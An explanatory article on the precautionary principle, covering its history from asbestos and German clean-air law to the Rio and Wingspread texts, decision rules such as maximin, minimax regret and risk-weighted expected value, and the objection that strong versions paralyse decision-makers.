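# The precautionary principle, public attitudes to technological risk, and advanced AI

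## What is the precautionary principle, and where did it come from?

The precautionary principle is a family of rules for making decisions about activities that might do serious harm while the science is still unsettled. The rules share the idea that uncertainty about a serious harm does not justify failing to guard against it. This idea took legal form in West German air pollution law in the 1970s, and governments have since written it into treaties on the climate, toxic chemicals and genetically modified organisms. In the European Union it also applies to food safety and public health. Supporters see it as a correction to a long habit of waiting for proof. Critics call it vague, paralysing or hostile to science. People now invoke it over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind the leading chatbots, and the work of building them.

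### A century of warnings about asbestos

Advocates of the principle often point to asbestos, and Gee and Greenberg tell the British side of that history in *Asbestos*. Mining began in Canada in 1879, and within twenty years manufacturers had developed more than a hundred products from the mineral. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that the dust was injuring workers. A government medical inspector had examined it under a microscope and found sharp, jagged particles. A year later a London doctor, Montague Murray, examined a 33-year-old man who had worked with asbestos for fourteen years. The man told him that he was the only one of the ten people in his first workroom who was still alive. Murray presented the case to a government inquiry into industrial disease in 1906, and added that factories were by then reportedly taking more care over dust.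 Nobody checked the man's account of the nine deaths, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes. In the same year a French inspector reported about fifty deaths among women who worked in asbestos textiles, but that report had little effect either.

British officials looked again in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence to justify further action, but by 1918 North American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. Britain had no proper health study until 1930, when two government inspectors, Merewether and Price, published their examination of 363 workers. A quarter of them had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, as did 66% of those with twenty years or more in the trade. The true rate was probably higher, since the study left out anyone who had already quit because of ill health. Parliament's 1931 regulations were the first of their kind in the world, but they covered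 only parts of the manufacturing process, and the authorities had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer, and in 1960 doctors in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a normally rare cancer that can follow a few months' exposure. The British government adopted a complete ban in 1998, a hundred years after Deane's report.

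Asbestos was then killing about 3,000 people a year in the United Kingdom, and Gee and Greenberg put the likely toll across the European Union at 250,000 to 400,000 deaths over the following 35 years. They also cite a calculation that a Dutch ban in 1965, by which time experts had accepted the mesothelioma evidence, would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected in the Netherlands between 1969 and 2030. The country did not ban asbestos until 1993. The calculation comes from a study for Greenpeace Netherlands, which is not a neutral party, but even if the study overstated the effect of the delay by a factor of two, an earlier ban would have spared about 17,000 people.

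Commercial interest explains part of the delay. Directors of Turner Brothers, the firm whose workers Doll studied, tried to suppress his results. The rest comes from how slowly the evidence emerges. Asbestos diseases take ten to forty years to appear, so a study can only measure the effects of exposures long past. Factories have usually become less dusty in the meantime, and somebody can always reply that present conditions are safe, much as Murray did in 1906. Testing that reply takes another twenty to forty years, and then somebody can make it again. Anyone who insists on proof of harm under current conditions will therefore never get it in time to act on a hazard of this kind.

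Asbestos also saved lives through fireproofing and brake linings, and in 1967 *The Lancet* argued that it could save more people than it endangered. Gee and Greenberg call this a gross underestimate of the harm and note that substitutes existed for most uses by the 1970s, some of them much earlier. A more general concern is the choice of example. Their chapter is one of fourteen case studies in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, all about things that authorities had once thought harmless. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of the opposite error, costly precaution against something that proved safe, but obtained no suitable case. The collection therefore shows that ignoring a warning can be ruinous, but not how often early warnings turn out to be true, which an official reading Deane's report in 1898 would have wanted to know.

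### The vocabulary of precaution

Writers on the subject distinguish risk, where people can reliably estimate the probabilities of the outcomes, from uncertainty, where they can't. An insurer covering house fires faces risk, while someone with a mushroom from an unfamiliar wood and no guidebook faces uncertainty. The European Environment Agency also distinguishes ignorance, an extreme form of uncertainty in which nobody has yet thought of the harm, and gives mesothelioma before 1959 as an example.

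The difference matters because the usual way of weighing a gamble, by its expected value, requires probabilities. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a raffle ticket with a one in a hundred chance of winning £50 has an expected value of 50p. If nobody knows how many tickets are in the drum, the expected value can't be calculated. Precautionary rules are proposals for how to choose when probabilities are unknown.

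Precaution also differs from prevention, which is action against a harm already known. Roping off a familiar rip current is prevention, while closing the beach because the water smells odd is precaution. The same measure can change from precaution to prevention as knowledge grows. In the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, David Gee gives the example of smoking. A government that acted in the 1950s or 1960s, when lung cancer was known only to be a likely consequence, would have been taking a precaution. By the 1990s the harm was beyond doubt, so the same action would have been prevention.

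The burden of proof is the duty to supply evidence, which can fall on those who want to proceed or on those who object. For example, learner drivers must satisfy an examiner before driving alone, but once qualified they keep their licence until someone else shows good reason to take it away. Finally, proportionality requires that a precaution be no more costly or restrictive than the threat warrants. Closing a building because of a wet floor would be disproportionate when a warning sign would do.

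A cholera outbreak in London in 1854 illustrates several of these ideas. The disease killed about 500 people around Golden Square in ten days. The physician John Snow found that nearly all of the 83 people who died in the first days had drunk from a pump in Broad Street, and he recommended taking it out of use. Most medical opinion was against him. The Royal College of Physicians had considered and rejected his theory that contaminated water spread the disease, and Robert Koch did not announce the discovery of the bacterium until thirty years later. The authorities still removed the pump handle. This risked depriving the neighbours of a convenient pump, with cleaner piped water close by, whereas leaving the handle in place would have led to more deaths if Snow was right. Few decisions are so easy. With asbestos, for example, it took decades to establish the danger, and a ban would have cost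 far more than removing a pump handle.

### From German forests to UNESCO

The principle's German name is *Vorsorgeprinzip*, and *Vorsorge* means something like foresight or provision for the future. In the 1970s, German scientists and policy-makers were trying to deal with *Waldsterben*, "forest death". They suspected that air pollution was one of the causes but couldn't prove it. The European Environment Agency's history traces the principle to the German Clean Air Act of 1974, and says a government report elaborated on it in 1985. The principle called for action before there was full proof, along with research and monitoring to catch hazards early, cleaner methods of production, and proportionality between the cost of a measure and its likely benefit. Considering the costs of precaution was therefore part of the German principle from the start.

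The principle gained international recognition in 1982, when the United Nations General Assembly adopted the World Charter for Nature. Under the charter, activities "should not proceed" when their possible adverse effects are not fully understood. Governments at the 1990 North Sea Conference were nearly as firm, committing to act on persistent toxic substances even when there was "no scientific evidence to prove a causal link" between emissions and effects.

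The most famous wording is milder. Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* states that where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty" is not a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures". Gee complains about the triple negative in this sentence. Because of this phrasing, the principle removes one excuse for inaction, but a government that follows it may still decline to act on other grounds, such as expense.

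In January 1998, about 35 environmentalists, lawyers, scientists and officials from North America and Europe met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Racine, Wisconsin. They wanted a firmer principle than the one in the Rio text. Their *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) states that when an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, precautionary measures "should be taken" even if scientists have not fully established every link between cause and effect. It also places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity rather than on the public. Unlike the Rio text, it was written by individuals and bound no government.

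The EU treaty prescribed the principle for environmental policy without defining it, and the EU was in dispute with the United States over hormones in beef and genetically modified organisms. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) supplied guidelines and extended the principle to human, animal and plant health. The principle applies where a scientific evaluation, as complete as possible, leaves "reasonable grounds for concern" but cannot determine the risk with enough certainty. Measures must then be proportionate, non-discriminatory, consistent with earlier measures, based on an examination of costs and benefits, and open to revision as the science develops. In the Commission's view, a ban is sometimes the only adequate response, but a research programme, a public warning or a considered decision to do nothing can also count as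 precaution. The Commission also wanted to stop governments from using the principle to disguise protectionism.

It took a middle course on the burden of proof. EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, explains that European consumers must in most cases show that a product is dangerous. Medicines, pesticides and food additives are exceptions, because their makers need approval before they can sell them. For other products, the authorities may shift the burden to the producer, but only case by case.

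UNESCO's commission on the ethics of science and technology produced its own definition in 2005, which the New World Encyclopedia's *Precautionary principle* describes as a compromise meant to answer critics of the earlier wordings. It calls for action to avoid or diminish "morally unacceptable harm that is scientifically plausible but uncertain". The phrase "morally unacceptable" makes explicit a judgement that "serious" had left implicit in earlier wordings. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) still found no universally accepted definition, and it reported that interpretations differ mainly over how much scientific uncertainty should prompt the authorities to act.

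### Weak and strong versions

Most of the disagreement is visible in the two wordings that Ekman, in *Precautionary principle*, considers the most influential.

| | United Nations, Rio, 1992 | Wingspread Conference, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | "Serious or irreversible damage" to the environment | Any threat of harm to human health or the environment |
| Evidence | Less than full scientific certainty | Some causal links not fully established |
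| Action | No postponing of measures on grounds of uncertainty | Precautionary measures "should be taken" |
| Cost | Measures must be cost-effective | No cost test, but a review of all alternatives, including no action |
| Burden of proof | Not mentioned | On the proponent of the activity |

Weak versions of the precautionary principle permit precaution without proof of harm, while strong versions require precaution or bar an activity until someone shows it to be safe. The Rio Declaration is the usual example of a weak version, and the Wingspread Statement of a strong one. The weak idea is hardly controversial in daily life, since people fit smoke alarms without evidence that their own kitchen will catch fire. A strong rule would require every household to fit an alarm, or forbid cooking until the cook had shown that no fire could start.

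Versions of the principle vary more than the two labels suggest. Wingspread is strong in that it demands a response, but a warning notice might satisfy it as well as a ban, because the text sets no minimum. A single institution can also use more than one version. Ekman quotes a definition from the European Union's legal portal under which a policy or action "should not be carried out" if it might cause harm and scientists do not yet agree on it. That is much stronger than the Commission's communication, which calls for weighing costs and allows for doing nothing. Two people who say they support "the precautionary principle" in European law may therefore support quite different rules.

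### Three blanks to fill

Following the philosophers Per Sandin and Neil Manson, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* says that most formulations of the principle include a harm, some uncertainty about it, and an action in response. Each formulation has to specify how bad the harm must be, how much evidence is enough, and what action to take. The harm and evidence requirements together make up the trigger, the condition that must hold before the principle applies.

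Official texts often leave parts of the principle undefined. Turner and Hartzell, in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, object that the Wingspread statement does not define a threat of harm or specify who must bear the cost of precaution. According to the European Environment Agency, the evidence required can range from reasonable grounds for concern to the criminal court's "beyond reasonable doubt", and the choice between them is a political decision with ethical consequences. The European Commission says decision-makers should consider the views of a minority of scientists, provided the minority is credible and reputable. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body took a similar position in 2001, when it upheld the French ban on asbestos against a Canadian challenge. It held that a country may base health policy on qualified and respected opinion that most scientists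 do not share.

We can't say whether Britain should have applied the precautionary principle to asbestos in 1898 without specifying the measure, because different measures require different amounts of evidence. Officials had an inspector's report, a microscopic examination and some cases of lung damage that doctors had attributed to asbestos. That was ample evidence for requiring exhaust fans and surveying deaths among asbestos workers, which Gee and Greenberg think feasible at the time. It is far more doubtful that it was enough for a total ban, given what people then knew about theatre fires and how little they knew about cancer.

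People who debate the principle also tend to confuse how the public responds to uncertain risks with how it should respond. Researchers can use surveys and experiments to find out whether people become more cautious when a technology's dangers are uncertain, and whether they want its makers to prove it safe. Whether people ought to reason this way is a separate question about rationality, fairness and the consequences of error, and it isn't settled by how many people do.

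## What exactly does the principle tell a decision-maker to do?

The official texts on the precautionary principle leave open much of what following it involves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts philosophers' proposals for what it requires into rules for choosing actions, rules about evidence and rules about procedure, with some proposals combining these.

An invented case illustrates the differences. A company wants to release a new technology, and nobody knows whether it is safe. A regulator can permit the release, permit it with safeguards, or ban it. The numbers show the value of each result to everyone affected, with a ban set at zero.

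| | If the technology is safe | If it is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | −10,000 |
| Release with safeguards | 60 | −50 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 |

The safeguards reduce the yield of a safe technology from 100 to 60, but they prevent nearly all the damage from a harmful one. A rule for choosing acts picks out a row of the table. A rule about evidence covers how the regulator should judge which column she is in, and a rule about procedure settles who must supply the evidence and which arguments she may accept.

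### False alarms and missed harms

A regulator can misjudge the evidence in two ways. She can treat a safe technology as harmful (a false alarm, or type I error) or a harmful one as safe (a missed harm, or type II error). With a given amount of evidence, she can usually make one mistake rarer only by making the other more common. Scientists mostly guard against false alarms, because other researchers will build on a mistaken finding. They assume there is no effect unless strong data show otherwise. Philosophers who read the precautionary principle as a rule about evidence think regulators should guard more against missed harms. In the table, safeguards on a technology that turns out to be safe waste 40, whereas leaving them off a harmful one loses an extra 9,950.

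The German philosopher Hans Jonas proposed a "heuristic of fear", which gives pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones. Harris and Holm, two critics of the principle, replied that anyone who regularly discounts evidence of safety will form a distorted picture of the world, and may do more harm than good by acting on it.

The usual defence is that a regulator can assume something without believing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from toxicology, where regulators often set a limit for people by dividing a dose that animals tolerate by 100. If rats tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people is half a milligram per kilogram. Regulators can use this limit without believing that people are a hundred times more sensitive than rats. It is a default, which they should replace when better data arrive. This answers Harris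 and Holm as long as officials keep the default separate from their best estimate, so that nobody mistakes a safety margin for a finding about the chemical.

### Who must prove what

The mildest procedural rule limits which arguments people may use. The Rio Declaration, for example, rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay. Rules about the burden of proof go further. Critics often take them to require proof of absolute safety, which nobody could supply. Defenders mean evidence that meets some standard, and most of the disagreement is about how high to set it. Rippe and Willemsen (2018) set it very high in *The Idea of Precaution*. Drawing on a report by Switzerland's federal ethics committee on non-human biotechnology, they argue that people whose activities raise fears of serious environmental damage must show that such damage is "extremely improbable or scientifically absurd".

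Who bears the burden of proof also affects how much people learn about a product's risks. A company has a reason to test its product if it must show that the product is safe, but it may prefer not to if it can keep selling until somebody else demonstrates harm. Alessandra Arcuri, who favours a procedural version of the principle, would divide the burden. People who want a restriction would need some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and the company would have to provide information about its product to get approval.

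The philosopher Martin Peterson has proposed a procedure that comes closer to choosing a row. The decision-maker strikes out every option with any chance at all of an outcome below some fixed level, then chooses among the rest by other means. If the level is −1,000, the regulator strikes out unrestricted release and still has to decide between safeguards and a ban. But almost every real option has some tiny chance of ending in disaster, so a regulator who took "any chance at all" literally would strike out nearly all of them.

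### Worst cases and regrets

The best-known precautionary rule for choosing acts is maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is −10,000 for release, −50 for release with safeguards and 0 for a ban, so a regulator who follows maximin bans the technology. She doesn't need probabilities or exact values, only a ranking of the outcomes from best to worst.

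The drawback of maximin is that only the worst case counts. Suppose a timid option yields 7 if things go well and 6 if they go badly, while a bolder one yields 15 or 5. A decision-maker following maximin takes the timid option, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1, even if she is 99% sure that things will go well.

Minimax regret also works without probabilities, but it accounts for missed benefits. An option's regret is the difference between what it yields and what the best option would have yielded in the same circumstances. If the technology is safe, release is best and yields 100; if it is harmful, a ban is best and yields 0. The regulator subtracts each entry from the best one in its column and chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

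| | Regret if safe | Regret if harmful | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Release with safeguards | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Ban | 100 | 0 | 100 |

She therefore chooses safeguards. A ban protects her completely against a harmful technology, but if the technology is safe she has thrown away 100.

The two rules can disagree about which option is the cautious one. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a lake that is dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway, or might fail. The treatment would also harm animals that drink the water. Hansson puts the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. The worst result of treatment is a dead lake and harmed animals, at −17, while the worst result of doing nothing is −12, so maximin favours doing nothing.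 The largest regret is 5 for treatment and 7 for doing nothing, so minimax regret favours treatment. Hansson thinks doing nothing is the truly precautionary choice, because it avoids the worst result. The economists Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret as a reading of the principle, partly because it gives some weight to lost benefits. Many people would presumably call treating the lake the precaution. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), points out that a principle meant to guide policy can't be identical to two rules that contradict each other.

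Expected value does require probabilities. If *p* is the probability that the technology is harmful, the options are worth:

- Release: 100(1 − *p*) − 10,000*p* = 100 − 10,100*p*
- Release with safeguards: 60(1 − *p*) − 50*p* = 60 − 110*p*
- Ban: 0

Release is better than safeguards when 100 − 10,100*p* is greater than 60 − 110*p*, which is when *p* is below 40/9,990, or about 0.4%. Safeguards are better than a ban when 60 − 110*p* is above zero, which is when *p* is below 60/110, or about 55%. Above that, a ban is best. At a 1% chance of harm, for example, release is worth −1 and safeguards are worth 58.9. Someone who follows maximin would ban the technology whether the chance of harm was 1% or one in a million.

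### Gardiner's conditions

Stephen Gardiner (2004), in *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, defends maximin only for a limited class of cases. He takes three conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls, and in later work he added that the feared outcomes must be realistic. Maximin is then reasonable when:

1. the decision-makers have no probabilities for the outcomes, or good reason to doubt the ones they have;
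2. they care little about anything they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
3. the options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes;
4. the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner thinks climate change plausibly qualifies. Some of the predicted outcomes are catastrophic, and nobody knows the probability of abrupt change. The condition about gains is the hardest to meet, and for it he relies on an estimate that stabilising emissions would cost about 2% of world production. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who calculated in 1997 that a permanent 2% loss would delay a doubling of American income per head from 2060 to 2062. If that is the full cost, people could reasonably care little about it compared with avoiding a possible catastrophe.

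The restricted rule does not support a ban in the three-option case. The third condition fails because, although release could have an unacceptable outcome, a loss of 50 under safeguards is hardly unacceptable when the technology might bring a gain of 60. The rule would support a ban if release were the only alternative and people cared little about the 100 they might gain.

Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the choice too easy. Suppose the only options are release and a ban, and a safe release would yield a benefit of just 1. Maximin and minimax regret both favour a ban, as does expected value if the probability of harm is above about 0.01%. Because these rules agree, the case doesn't show which to follow when precaution means giving up large benefits, and those are the precautions governments argue about. A different objection, in *There is no core to precaution* (2009), is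 that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions about precaution better than Gardiner's rule does, and that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong. Gardiner can accept much of this, since he presents his rule as a core of the principle. The rule does show that maximin is sometimes sensible, but it doesn't settle the hard cases.

### Ignoring remote possibilities

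Almost every defender of the principle needs something like Gardiner's fourth condition, because without it any imaginable disaster would justify a restriction. Jeroen Hopster lists several names for it, including Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement" and Carter and Peterson's *de minimis* requirement, named after the legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

Such a requirement needs a test that doesn't use probabilities, because under Gardiner's first condition nobody has reliable ones. This rules out the obvious test, which is to ignore anything less likely than, say, one in a million. The philosopher David Resnik instead asks whether there are scientific arguments for taking the threat seriously, such as a close precedent or a good fit with accepted theory.

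Beyleveld and Brownsword, in *Emerging Technologies, Extreme Uncertainty, and the Principle of Rational Precautionary Reasoning*, cite a classification of the risks of genetically modified crops as probabilistic, hypothetical or speculative. Probabilistic risks have support from both theory and observation. For example, an American advisory panel rejected StarLink maize after finding that one of its proteins resisted digestion and might cause allergies. Hypothetical risks fit accepted theory, but nobody has observed them. One example is the possibility that DNA for antibiotic resistance could pass from a crop to bacteria in the gut. Speculative risks have neither kind of support. A regulator could reasonably require safeguards against a hypothetical risk and ignore a speculative one without estimating the probability of either.

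### Steel's proportional version

Steel's version combines the three readings. Its most basic part, which Steel calls the meta-precautionary principle, is that a regulator should avoid any decision method that stalls when the science is unsettled. Cost-benefit analysis can stall this way if officials refuse to act until someone has shown that the expected benefits exceed the expected costs.

Steel treats the harm, the level of evidence and the precaution as adjustable, subject to proportionality. He divides proportionality into two tests, consistency and efficiency. Consistency requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution does not also count against it. Efficiency requires the regulator to choose the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test.

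Suppose the regulator adopts a rule that she must prevent any scientifically plausible loss greater than 1,000. The rule excludes release but permits safeguards or a ban, because neither could lead to a loss that large. Safeguards are more efficient, since they sacrifice 40 if the technology is safe, while a ban sacrifices 100. Now suppose that the technology is a treatment for a dangerous disease, and that banning it could plausibly cause a loss of 2,000. The same rule would then count against the ban, so the ban would fail the consistency test. Steel uses this test to answer the objection that the principle forbids the precautions it recommends.

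The result depends heavily on the regulator's choice of 1,000. With a limit of 10, she would have to reject safeguards too and ban the technology. Steel suggests that she start from a safety target and then require as little evidence as she can without making the rule inconsistent. That order is sensible, but it gives her no way to choose the target. Neil Manson makes a similar point about the word "catastrophe" in his review of the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Steel considers climate change a potential catastrophe because millions of people could suffer severely, but denies that a carbon tax costing 1% to 3.5% of world output by 2050 would be one. Manson finds both judgements plausible but sees no general account of how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one.

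Manson also worries that Steel's regulator would count the same harm two or three times. Scientists would lean towards finding a genetically modified crop harmful, and officials would then assess their report under a precautionary rule, which they had chosen because the government favours precaution. This could easily happen. If toxicologists have already divided the dose that animals tolerate by 100, an official who mistakes the result for a best estimate and adds her own margin of ten will set the limit at a thousandth of that dose, perhaps without realising it. Agencies could guard against this by stating each safety margin and who added it.

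### How much is safety worth?

Christian Munthe, a Swedish philosopher, doubts that any formal rule can tell a decision-maker what to do. In his entry on the principle for the *International Encyclopedia of Ethics*, revised in 2020, he argues that a lack of precaution is a moral problem because it exposes people to risks that nobody has shown to be acceptable. But every safety measure also brings costs and risks of its own, so decision-makers have to work out how much of these it is ethically acceptable to take on for the sake of precaution. In an earlier book he concluded that "we do not need a precautionary principle", but a policy with the right degree of precaution.

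In the three-option case, moving from release to safeguards gives up 40 if the technology is safe and saves 9,950 if it is harmful, or about 249 units saved for each unit given up. Moving from safeguards to a ban gives up a further 60 if the technology is safe and saves only a further 50 if it is harmful. Unless the regulator thinks harm is more likely than not, she seems to have little reason to take the second step. A regulator following maximin would take both, because she never considers what she loses if the technology is safe.

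Munthe counts waiting to learn more as one of the options. He thinks there may be something wrong with deciding on poor information when better information was available, even if the decision turns out well. Waiting can also be assessed by its expected value. If the chance of harm is 1%, the regulator's best immediate choice is safeguards, with an expected value of 58.9. If a perfect test could tell her whether the technology was safe, she would release it 99 times in 100 and ban it otherwise, for an average of 99. The test is therefore worth about 40, minus whatever people lose while they wait for the result.

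Munthe offers no formula for how much to sacrifice for precaution, but his approach rules out absolute prohibitions. Jonas held that nobody may ever risk the extinction of humanity, however small the chance. Munthe replies that every option carries some slight risk of extinction, so an absolute ban doesn't help a decision-maker compare them.

### Is this just expected value with a heavily weighted catastrophe?

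An economist might say that none of this requires a special principle, because she can give a catastrophe a very large negative value and maximise expected value as usual. If the worst outcome in the table were −100,000 instead of −10,000, release would be the best choice only when the chance of harm was below about 0.04%. The supposed rule about evidence also follows from the expected-value calculation. Safeguards become worthwhile at a probability equal to the loss from a false alarm divided by the combined losses from a false alarm and a missed harm, or 40 divided by 9,990. When a missed harm is much worse than a false alarm, a small probability is enough. The philosopher Greg Bognar argues similarly against Gardiner that maximising expected utility leads to the same choice wherever restricted maximin applies, and also works where restricted maximin doesn't apply.

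**Unreliable probabilities.** One reply is that the regulator often has no probability to put into the calculation. Bognar would have her treat the possible outcomes as equally likely. At a 50% chance of harm, safeguards are worth 5, slightly better than a ban. But suppose she lists two ways the technology could do equal harm and one way it could be safe. The chance of harm becomes two in three, safeguards are worth about −13, and a ban becomes the best option, although she has learned nothing about the technology. This is the sort of mistake Hansson calls the "tuxedo fallacy", which is to treat the world like a casino with known odds.

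More often, experts can give a range. If they put the chance of harm between 0.1% and 5%, release is better than safeguards by 30 at the bottom of the range and worse by about 460 at the top. Expected value gives no single answer unless the regulator picks a number within the range, but she has good reason to choose safeguards because wrongly choosing release could be much worse than wrongly choosing safeguards. Beyleveld and Brownsword defend a similar argument for the extreme case in which experts can say only that the probability is between 0 and 1. In their view, precaution is then rational if the harm would be worse than losing the benefit unnecessarily. By that test, a ban is better than release, since a loss of 10,000 is worse than forgoing 100, but safeguards are better than a ban, since a loss of 50 is not as bad as forgoing 60. When there are only two options to compare, the test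 is equivalent to minimax regret.

The reply has limits. If the experts' estimates range from 1% to 20%, safeguards have the highest expected value across the whole range, and the regulator needs no further principle. Uncertainty also doesn't justify every precautionary rule. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, Stewart (2024) examines a rule that rejects whichever option makes catastrophe more likely and treats options with equal chances of catastrophe as tied. He proves that this rule conflicts with the modest idea that making a bad outcome less likely is an improvement, other things being equal. The proof doesn't require numerical probabilities or a complete ranking of outcomes. The rule's treatment of ties is an obvious weakness, because two options with the same 1% chance of catastrophe would count as tied even if one was far more likely to go well otherwise.

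**Risk aversion.** Expected utility theory already allows for some caution, because losing £1,000 hurts a poor person more than a rich one. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that people can reasonably be more cautious than this. Offered a certain $4 or a coin toss that pays $10 for heads and nothing for tails, people who value money equally may still choose differently, because some care more about avoiding the worse result. On her account, the value of a two-outcome gamble is its worse outcome plus a fraction of the possible improvement. Under expected value, that fraction is the probability of the better outcome. A risk-avoidant person uses a smaller fraction, which is that probability raised to a power greater than one. In her example, a power of 2.5 puts about 82% of the weight on the worse half of the possibilities, which Buchak tentatively considers close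 to the limit of what is reasonable. She thinks maximin goes too far, because it puts all the weight on the worst outcome.

With her power of 2.5, the options in the table are worth:

- Release: −10,000 + 10,100(1 − *p*)^2.5
- Release with safeguards: −50 + 110(1 − *p*)^2.5
- Ban: 0

Release is now best only if the chance of harm is below about 0.16%, compared with 0.4% under expected value, and a ban is best above about 27% instead of 55%. An economist could get fairly close to these figures by counting every loss as about three times as bad in an expected-value calculation. The two methods differ when people repeat a choice many times. Over thousands of coin tosses, the average payment will be very close to $5, so under Buchak's theory nearly everyone should prefer the tosses to the certain $4. Someone who trebles every loss would stay just as wary of losses however often she gambled. Buchak's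 theory therefore adds most to expected-value reasoning when the choice is a single gamble with very high stakes, which is how she sees climate policy.

Buchak also argues that decision-makers should be more cautious on behalf of others than they need to be for themselves. If they don't know how someone feels about risk, they should assume the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable. She imagines a carpool driver who finds that the back seatbelts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to stop and fix the belts, even if that makes everyone late.

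In Buchak's climate example, an industrial policy gives future people a 5% chance of a disaster worth −10,000 and otherwise a benefit of 500. A precautionary policy cuts the chance of disaster to 1% but provides no benefit. The industrial policy has the higher expected value, at −25 compared with −100. With her power of 2.5, the figures become roughly −764 and −248, so the precautionary policy ranks higher. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the two methods can favour different policies even when everyone accepts the same probabilities. Buchak admits that she can't explain why people who suffer a disaster are entitled to complain that the decision was too risky, while people who miss out on a benefit aren't entitled to complain that it was too cautious. Without an explanation, her rule rests largely on intuitions about cases like the seatbelts.

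**Duties to others.** Another reason for precaution is that the people who bear a risk may not be the ones who benefit from it. Suppose the company and its customers would enjoy the gain of 100, while the loss of 10,000 would fall on people who live near its factory. At a 0.3% chance of harm, release has the higher expected value, about 70 compared with about 60 for safeguards. The difference would be the same if the neighbours received all the benefits, because expected value doesn't take into account who gains and who loses.

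Many philosophers think the distribution should matter, and *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025) lists several of their principles. One allows a risk only if the people exposed to it have agreed after learning the facts. Hansson's allows it if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Road traffic may be such a system, since most people who face the danger also benefit from the roads. Another principle forbids risks that give one party arbitrary power over another's safe options. The neighbours have not consented and do not benefit, so release at 0.3% fails at least the first two tests, even though it maximises expected value.

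These duties are less clear than they first appear. Van de Poel asks whether a 1% chance of treating someone as a mere means to an end is as bad as certainly doing so, and most traditional moral theories give no definite answer. Munthe adds that theories of rights tend to assume that exposing someone to a risk is a kind of harm, when they need to show it. It is also difficult to defend regulation by saying that the duty not to cause harm outweighs the duty to do good. Steel observes that regulating is itself a government action, so any harm it causes would fall under the weightier duty.

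Rippe and Willemsen try to avoid choosing between the theories. They argue that on any ethical theory of risk, people have a duty to take precautions when serious environmental damage is possible and its probability is uncertain. They leave open how much precaution the duty requires. In the three-option case, it would probably rule out release without safeguards, because no insurance policy could fully compensate the neighbours for a loss of 10,000 that included their lives. It gives the neighbours a much weaker claim to a ban, because the worst loss with safeguards is 50, which a company might insure against and repay.

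## Does the principle contradict itself or forbid everything?

In the three-option case, the worst a ban could do was forgo a benefit, but real bans can kill people. If a government bans a pesticide because it may cause cancer, mosquitoes may multiply and spread malaria. Critics have used such conflicts to argue that the principle forbids everything, and some add that it can't be a rational rule for making choices.

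### Paralysis

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, argues that the principle is incoherent in its strongest forms. His target, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, is a rule that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. Applied to the pesticide, the argument runs:

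1. The strong principle forbids any course of action that might harm health, safety or the environment.
2. Permitting the pesticide might do so, because the chemical could cause cancer.
3. Banning it might do so too, because malaria could spread.
4. The government must either permit it or ban it.
5. The principle therefore forbids whatever the government does.

In *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar (2023) defend the principle but acknowledge that banning pesticides in developing countries may increase the risk of malaria, citing critics of the global campaign against DDT. Sunstein thinks people overlook the contradiction because they focus on one danger at a time.

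His complaint about weak versions such as the Rio text is that they are trivial, because everyone already complies with them. The long delay in regulating asbestos suggests otherwise, as do many other cases in which people cited the lack of conclusive proof to argue against regulation.

Defenders usually answer the charge of paralysis by rejecting its first premise. Alan Randall, an economist who defends a version of the principle, says Sunstein assumes both that any risk triggers it and that acting and not acting are about equally risky. Most formulations require a threat of serious harm, and often only one option poses such a threat. For instance, banning a pesticide in Denmark would not start a malaria epidemic.

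This doesn't help a country where both choices threaten many lives. Steel makes the same objection to the common proposal to ignore harms with too little evidence behind them, since there may be enough evidence for the precaution's harms too. He also rejects Per Sandin's suggestion to judge a precaution only against the danger it is meant to prevent. On Sandin's view, giving antibiotics before surgery is a precaution against infection, and the spread of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. But a hospital deciding when to prescribe antibiotics has no good reason to ignore resistance.

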